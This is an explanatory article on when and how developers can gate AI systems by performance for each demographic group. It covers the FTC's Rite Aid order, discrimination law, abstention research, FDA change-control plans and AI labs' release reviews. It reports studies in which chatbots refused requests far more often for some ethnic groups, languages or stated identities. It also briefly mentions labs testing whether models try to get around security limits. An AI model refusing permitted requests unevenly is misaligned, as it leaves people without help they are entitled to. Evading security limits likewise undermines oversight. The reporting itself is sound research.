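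The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company had not tested its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it or asked whether anyone else had, even though one supplier's contract disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. Rite Aid also let stores enroll blurry photos, gave employees little training and did not track how often matches were wrong. According to the complaint, one enrolled image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores across the country. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly white areas.

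Rite Aid settled, and the FTC's order banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. After the ban, before using a similar system, Rite Aid would have to test its accuracy and assess whether errors varied by race, sex, age or disability, then repeat the tests at least once a year. If it couldn't control the risks, it would have to stop using the system.

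The FTC's order against Rite Aid is a real gate because it requires testing by group before release and includes a duty to shut the system down. But it bound only Rite Aid, which has since gone bankrupt and closed its stores. The FTC relied on a general ban on "unfair" business practices rather than discrimination law. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether failing to test for differences between groups is unfair in itself.

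The FTC's priorities have also changed. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the subject. According to Arnold & Porter, the statement warns that laws like Colorado's may push developers to alter accurate outputs, and that federal law may override those laws. The proposal doesn't withdraw the Rite Aid order, and a company that never checks its system's accuracy could still face a similar case.

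### May a developer decline to serve a group?

The answer depends on the trait and the service. This table summarizes the rules for private consumer services outside medicine in simplified form. US states often go further than federal law.

| Group excluded | US federal law | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A race | Unlawful to refuse a contract because of race | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
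| One sex | No general ban | Unlawful, but some single-sex services are allowed |
| An age group | No general ban | Allowed for under-18s, and for adults if proportionate |
| Disabled people | Businesses open to the public may exclude them only if necessary | Unlawful to exclude them because they are disabled, and businesses must make reasonable adjustments |

EU law bans direct race discrimination in services and health care. It permits limits based on sex if they are justified and proportionate. It has no general ban on age or disability discrimination in consumer services, though member states may have their own.

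US disability law comes closest to addressing thin evidence. The Justice Department's rules let a business impose safety requirements only if they are based on "actual risks" and not on speculation or stereotypes. A company could rely on this rule if tests showed that its software endangers blind users, but it would have a much weaker defense if it had never tested the software on them.

Medical indications are different. When the FDA authorized DermaSensor only for people aged 40 and over, it had reviewed the reason for the age limit, and doctors could still use the device on younger patients. Sex and age also often directly affect anatomy and disease.

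In 2005 the FDA approved BiDil, a heart failure drug, with an indication specifically for patients who identified as Black, after a trial that enrolled only such patients. Many scholars criticized the decision, but the approval stood.

A consumer app that refused to work for Black users would have none of these features. It would turn people away with no doctor to make an exception and perhaps no regulator to approve the reason. A court could treat skin tone as a proxy for race, and many laws, including Britain's Equality Act, also protect color. The developer might therefore fail if it argued that it excluded people by skin tone, which affects the photograph, and not by race, even though DermaSensor's trial showed that the two differ.

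The developer could also argue that being denied a harmful product is not worse treatment. This is reasonable when tests show the app misses most melanomas on dark skin. The argument is weak when there is little evidence, because the excluded person may be losing a benefit. A warning like SkinVision's carries less legal risk than a refusal, since the customer can still use the app.

Under one exception in Britain's Equality Act, a business that generally provides a service only for people who share a trait may turn others away if it reasonably thinks serving them is impracticable. It is an open question whether this covers an AI system built on one group's data.

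British public bodies also have a duty to take reasonable steps to check whether the technology they use is biased by race or sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had broken the law by using live face recognition without checking for this adequately. The supplier had refused to share details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. Private companies do not generally have this duty.

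Scholars disagree with the US government about how far developers may use race to fix a system. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that taking race into account to remove bias from a model is not automatically disparate treatment. Hellman has argued that the law permits some uses of race within an algorithm to make it more accurate. The Justice Department's argument in the Colorado case supports a stricter view, and the courts have not settled the question.

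Testing a system on every group and publishing the results is much safer legally than excluding anyone, because it treats nobody worse. If the results are poor, the developer can improve the system or delay it for everybody without singling out a race. Deploying it only for some races carries the most legal risk, even where that would be the fairest option.

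## How can a developer apply a group threshold and be held to it?

A developer can apply a group threshold fairly reliably when a professional decides who uses the software. This is much harder with a consumer app, because the developer often doesn't know who the user is. Having the software decline uncertain cases is a poor substitute for knowing who the user is, and it can widen the gaps between groups. Nearly every step of a gate has a precedent in medicine or in AI companies' own safety reviews. The weakest step is usually the deadline for supplying missing evidence. The best way to enforce that deadline is to have permission for the whole product expire if the evidence doesn't arrive.

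### Finding out who the user is

| Method | Typical errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | People may misjudge the trait, or lie if the answer locks them out | The user chooses what to reveal, but the developer then holds sensitive data |
| Use location | Most places contain many groups, and people travel or hide their location | Low for a country, high for an exact address |
| Detect the language | Bilingual people switch languages, and short messages are hard to classify | Low, since the developer already has the text |
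| Infer the trait from a face, voice or writing style | Many wrongful exclusions when the group is small | High, since the software profiles everyone |
| Rely on a professional | Staff may forget the rule or misjudge the trait | Low if the person's records already include the trait |

Asking users which group they belong to is the simplest method, but they can't always answer accurately. DermaSensor's trial defined skin type by how easily skin burns and tans, and most of the patients it classed as type V or VI must have been White. A skin app that asked users how easily their skin burns and tans could turn away many people the gate wasn't meant to exclude.

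A user's answer to a question about a trait can also change how a system behaves. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models refused requests more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black. The difference almost disappeared when the prompt was in African American English and didn't state the user's identity. A developer that asks about a trait to apply a gate should therefore keep the answer out of the model's input.

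Inferring the trait works badly for small groups. Suppose 3% of an app's users belong to a group that the gate excludes, and the software correctly classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members. Among 10,000 users, it correctly excludes 285 of the 300 members and wrongly excludes 485 of the 9,700 non-members. Most of the people it excludes are therefore outside the group, and the developer has to analyze every user's face or voice to do this.

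Location and language are less intrusive but crude. Releasing a skin app in Norway before Nigeria would keep it from most people with very dark skin, but not from those who live in Norway. Someone who can't use a chatbot in Yoruba can often switch to English, where the developer may not know they are struggling.

A professional is usually better at identifying who belongs to the group, especially when it is defined by age, which is in the patient's records. But the developer still has to define the group correctly. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that trans women and very young women may also be scarce in breast cancer data, so restricting a tool to women would not exclude everyone for whom there is little evidence.

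### What happens when software abstains

Abstention seems to avoid the problem, because the software assesses each case without information about the person's group. But Vandersluis and Savulescu cite technical research that casts doubt on how reliably software can detect unfamiliar inputs or estimate its own confidence.

A model can be confidently wrong about a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom have not been diagnosed or treated.

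Suppose a model relies on a shortcut that raises its accuracy in group A and lowers it in group B.

| | Correct if the model always answers | Answered if it abstains when unsure | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 944 of 1,000 (94%) | 800 | 784 (98%) |
| Group B | 44 of 100 (44%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Everyone | 988 of 1,100 (90%) | 860 | 808 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but accuracy in group B falls. The model was right in half of the 40 group B cases it now declines, but in only 40% of the group B cases where it was confident. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that abstention worked.

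Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets, and average accuracy rose on all of them. In identifying hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On three other datasets, the worst-served group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between groups grew. When the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

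They also proved a result about when this happens, using a score for each answer that equals the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. If a group's scores follow a symmetric bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy in that group when the model starts out above 50% accuracy there, and lowers it when the model starts out below 50%. The remedy is to fix the model before letting it abstain. When they trained models to reduce errors in the worst-served group, abstention helped every group, but this training required group labels.

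Changing how the model measures confidence can help, but not reliably. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, set three image models to answer about 80% of a set of bird photographs. With a common measure of confidence, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for one group than average. A different measure cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second set of images, the same change raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it did no better than adding random noise to the confidence scores, which also evens out abstentions but makes them less useful.

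The groups in that study were image backgrounds, so the figures don't apply to people. But the results suggest that a developer has to test an abstention rule on each group and can't rely on its success elsewhere.

Chatbots and similar models also abstain by refusing to answer, and their refusal rates sometimes differ by group or language. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on images of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group, but Qwen2-VL refused for 35% of images of Black people and 51% of images of Asian people. *HealMed* (2026) found smaller differences on medical questions. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them across nine languages and 2% (8 of 400) in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. Differences can be much larger on political questions. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Grok refused 50% to 73% of longer questions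 about Swiss referendums when asked in French, and 22% to 27% when asked in German.

A gate should count abstentions as well as errors. If a tool abstains on 60 of a group's 100 cancers and detects 38 of the other 40, its sensitivity on the cases it answers is 95%, but clinicians still have to find most of the group's cancers themselves.

### Referrals, warnings and license terms

Abstention usually means referring the case to a person, who is assumed to decide as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave the clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and asked which of three treatments each patient needed.

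The researchers focused on diagnoses that the AI mostly got wrong. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's predictions cut this to 50%. When the software withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

Everyone in this group had seen the instructions, because before seeing any AI output they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not classify the patient as having the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. If software abstains more often for one patient group, those patients could be undertreated more often even though a doctor sees all of them.

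Instead of abstaining when a prediction is uncertain, software can show the prediction with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches under British discrimination law, using lending as one example. People with little credit history tend to get uncertain predictions, so software that abstains would send them to a slower manual review while other applicants got a quick decision. Sargeant and colleagues think that a yellow flag beside the prediction carries less legal risk, because the loan officer still sees the prediction. They are unsure whether it leads to better decisions, and cite research showing that people struggle to interpret uncertainty and often follow wrong recommendations.

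Neither paper tests a warning that a system may not work for the user's group. Doctors often prescribe drugs outside the uses on the label, which gives some reason to doubt that users would heed such a warning. A warning is most likely to help if it appears when the user is deciding and tells them what to do next, for example "Have a dermatologist check this mole whatever the app says."

License terms are even weaker. A developer can forbid customers from using a model for children or in an unsupported language. The threat of losing the license may deter a hospital, but it does little to deter an anonymous person who has already downloaded the model.

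Staged release gives developers more control when they host the system. They can open the product in one language or region, check the results, then move to the next. This is a gate only if each new stage depends on the results, since with fixed launch dates they would release the system however badly it performed.

### A gate from start to finish

A company that wants to sell a skin-cancer tool to hospitals should write down, before testing, the groups, the comparator, the threshold, the number of cancers it needs from each group and the largest acceptable share of abstentions. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to set thresholds in advance, and Microsoft already tells its teams to set targets for groups. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends a similar approach to severe dangers from AI, with companies setting risk thresholds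 beforehand and being ready to pause deployment if the safeguards aren't in place.

Naming the groups before seeing the data matters because the choice of groups changes the result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) measured three models' accuracy by skin tone. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 5 to 8 points with three groups, depending on the model, and 10 to 12 points with six. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because smaller groups give noisier results. But a developer that chose its groups after seeing the data could report the smaller gap. Even narrow categories can hide differences. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that people with less common skin tones were at risk of lower accuracy even within the majority skin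 type.

Someone outside the product team should then judge the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which deals with severe risks, is a partial precedent. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Since leadership can overrule the advisers, a company that used this structure to apply group thresholds should have to publish any decision to release a system against their advice.

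The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to each possible result:

| Result for a group | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool does better than the group's current care | Release it |
| The tool does worse | Exclude the group if hospitals can identify its members reliably, and otherwise delay the release |
| Too few cases to tell, and the group's current care is good | Study the tool first, for example in a silent trial |
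| Too few cases to tell, and the group's current care is poor | Release it conditionally, with a deadline for the missing evidence |

A restriction can be milder than exclusion. For example, the NHS requires extra human review when it uses DERM on black or brown skin.

The deadline for a conditional release should specify both a date and a number of cases from the group. The FDA's enrollment timetable for skin-cancer devices includes no such number.

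Once the tool is in use, somebody has to track its errors by group, which takes a long time for a small group. Hospitals will treat about 670 cancers before they have 20 from a group with 3% of the cancers, or 4,000 if the group's share is 0.5%. They would therefore need to pool their results. Unlike excluding people, monitoring doesn't require the company to know every patient's group, only the groups of a large enough sample of patients who agree to share that information.

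Finally, the company should commit to a result that triggers withdrawal. A count is clearer than a promise to respond to "concerning" results. For example, hospitals might stop using the tool for a group as soon as it misses six of the group's first 20 confirmed cancers. This rule would seldom reject a good tool. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows that AI companies already include conditions for halting development in their safety policies. The FTC's order against Rite Aid is a closer precedent because it linked regular testing by group to a duty to shut the system down.

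### Retesting after updates

Passing the gate once isn't enough, because an update can raise average performance and still harm a group. Suppose an update raises a tool's sensitivity for cancer from 94% to 95.5% in the majority but lowers it from 90% to 75% in a group that accounts for 3% of the cancers. Overall sensitivity still rises from 93.9% to 94.9%.

The FDA has a model for handling this, the predetermined change control plan. Companies normally need the FDA's permission for significant changes to a device. Under a 2022 law, they can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan has these parts:

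- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make, such as better performance for a defined group of patients
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and when to go back to the old one
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including bias, of each change alone and of all of them together.

The company must also check that the update hasn't unintentionally made the device worse, and monitor whether its performance changes for particular groups. If an update fails the plan's tests, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company departs from the plan anyway, the device may become illegal to sell.

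Such a plan would suit a conditional release well. A company could commit to retraining its tool on more images of dark skin and name the sensitivity that the new version must reach. But the plan protects a group from getting worse results only if the company lists that group's performance among its checks. The FDA's guidance on the plans is also nonbinding. Changes generally have to stay within the approved use, so a company that had excluded children would probably need a new application to include them.

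Retesting usually takes fewer cases than the original evaluation, because the company can run both versions on the same images. Suppose the new version misses six of a group's cancers that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, all six differences would favor the old one only 1 time in 64 (0.5⁶). The company should keep these test images away from the people training the model, or the model may improve on the test without improving on new patients.

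No chatbot seems to have gone through this process. As of June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices but apparently none that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

### Making deadlines bind

Drug companies often miss deadlines for studies that the law requires, so a developer's promise to supply evidence later needs enforcement. A fine works only if it is large and likely enough. If a study costs $3 million and the regulator fines one in five companies that fail to do it, the fine has to exceed $15 million to make doing the study cheaper, on average, than skipping it.

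Automatic expiry is usually stronger, because the company loses its permission unless it acts. Europe's one-year conditional drug approvals work this way.

A company has more reason to study a small group if permission for the whole product will expire without the evidence than if only permission to serve that group will. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year, including $500,000 (0.5%) from an underrepresented group. If only the permission to serve that group expires, the lost sales would take six years to equal the $3 million cost of the study. Many companies would let that permission lapse and exclude the group permanently. If permission for the whole product expires, the company stands to lose $100 million a year. NICE's conditions for DERM work this way.

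Expiry would also take a useful tool away from everyone else, so the company may expect the regulator to back down. A regulator could make the threat more credible by offering one short extension, and only to companies that have already recruited a set number of people from the group.

A public register of deadlines and results costs little and lets hospitals and journalists see who is late. But it isn't enough by itself, since many of the device studies on the FDA's public list are late.

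A large buyer, such as a health service, can refuse to renew a contract until the supplier provides results for each group. It can write that condition into the contract before it comes to depend on the product. This works much less well for consumer apps, because losing one customer matters little to the company.

Outside auditors can check whether a company's results are accurate if they have enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access but that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Auditing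 performance by group should be easier, because an auditor can run a private set of test cases through the ordinary product and needs internal data only to check how the product performs for real users.

### Do AI laboratories' release reviews consider groups?

AI laboratories apparently do not apply group thresholds, although they have many of the procedures needed to do so. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

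The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. Among other things, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get around security limits, and adds filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None of the tests that 日本時事新聞 describes measures how well the model works for older people, disabled people or speakers of particular languages.

This is typical of the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, and described all twelve as plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) likewise says its *Preparedness Framework* concerns "the most serious risks from advanced AI systems". There is a reasonable case for keeping that focus, since reviewers with too many duties may neglect the most serious ones. A company could give the job to a separate committee, as long as that committee had the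 same power to delay a release.

That power can be real. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said in court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI.

The period of staff use is less helpful for checking how a model performs for underrepresented groups than for finding other risks. OpenAI watches how a model behaves in its employees' work before releasing it to the public, but few of those employees are likely to be over 80, and none are children. The company would have to recruit outside testers to learn how well the model works for those groups.

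Language would be the easiest place to start, because developers already have the scores. A review could require each model to reach at least 90% of its English score in a language before the company lists that language as supported. In Anthropic's June 2026 comparison, the best model would have passed in Yoruba and the weakest would have failed.
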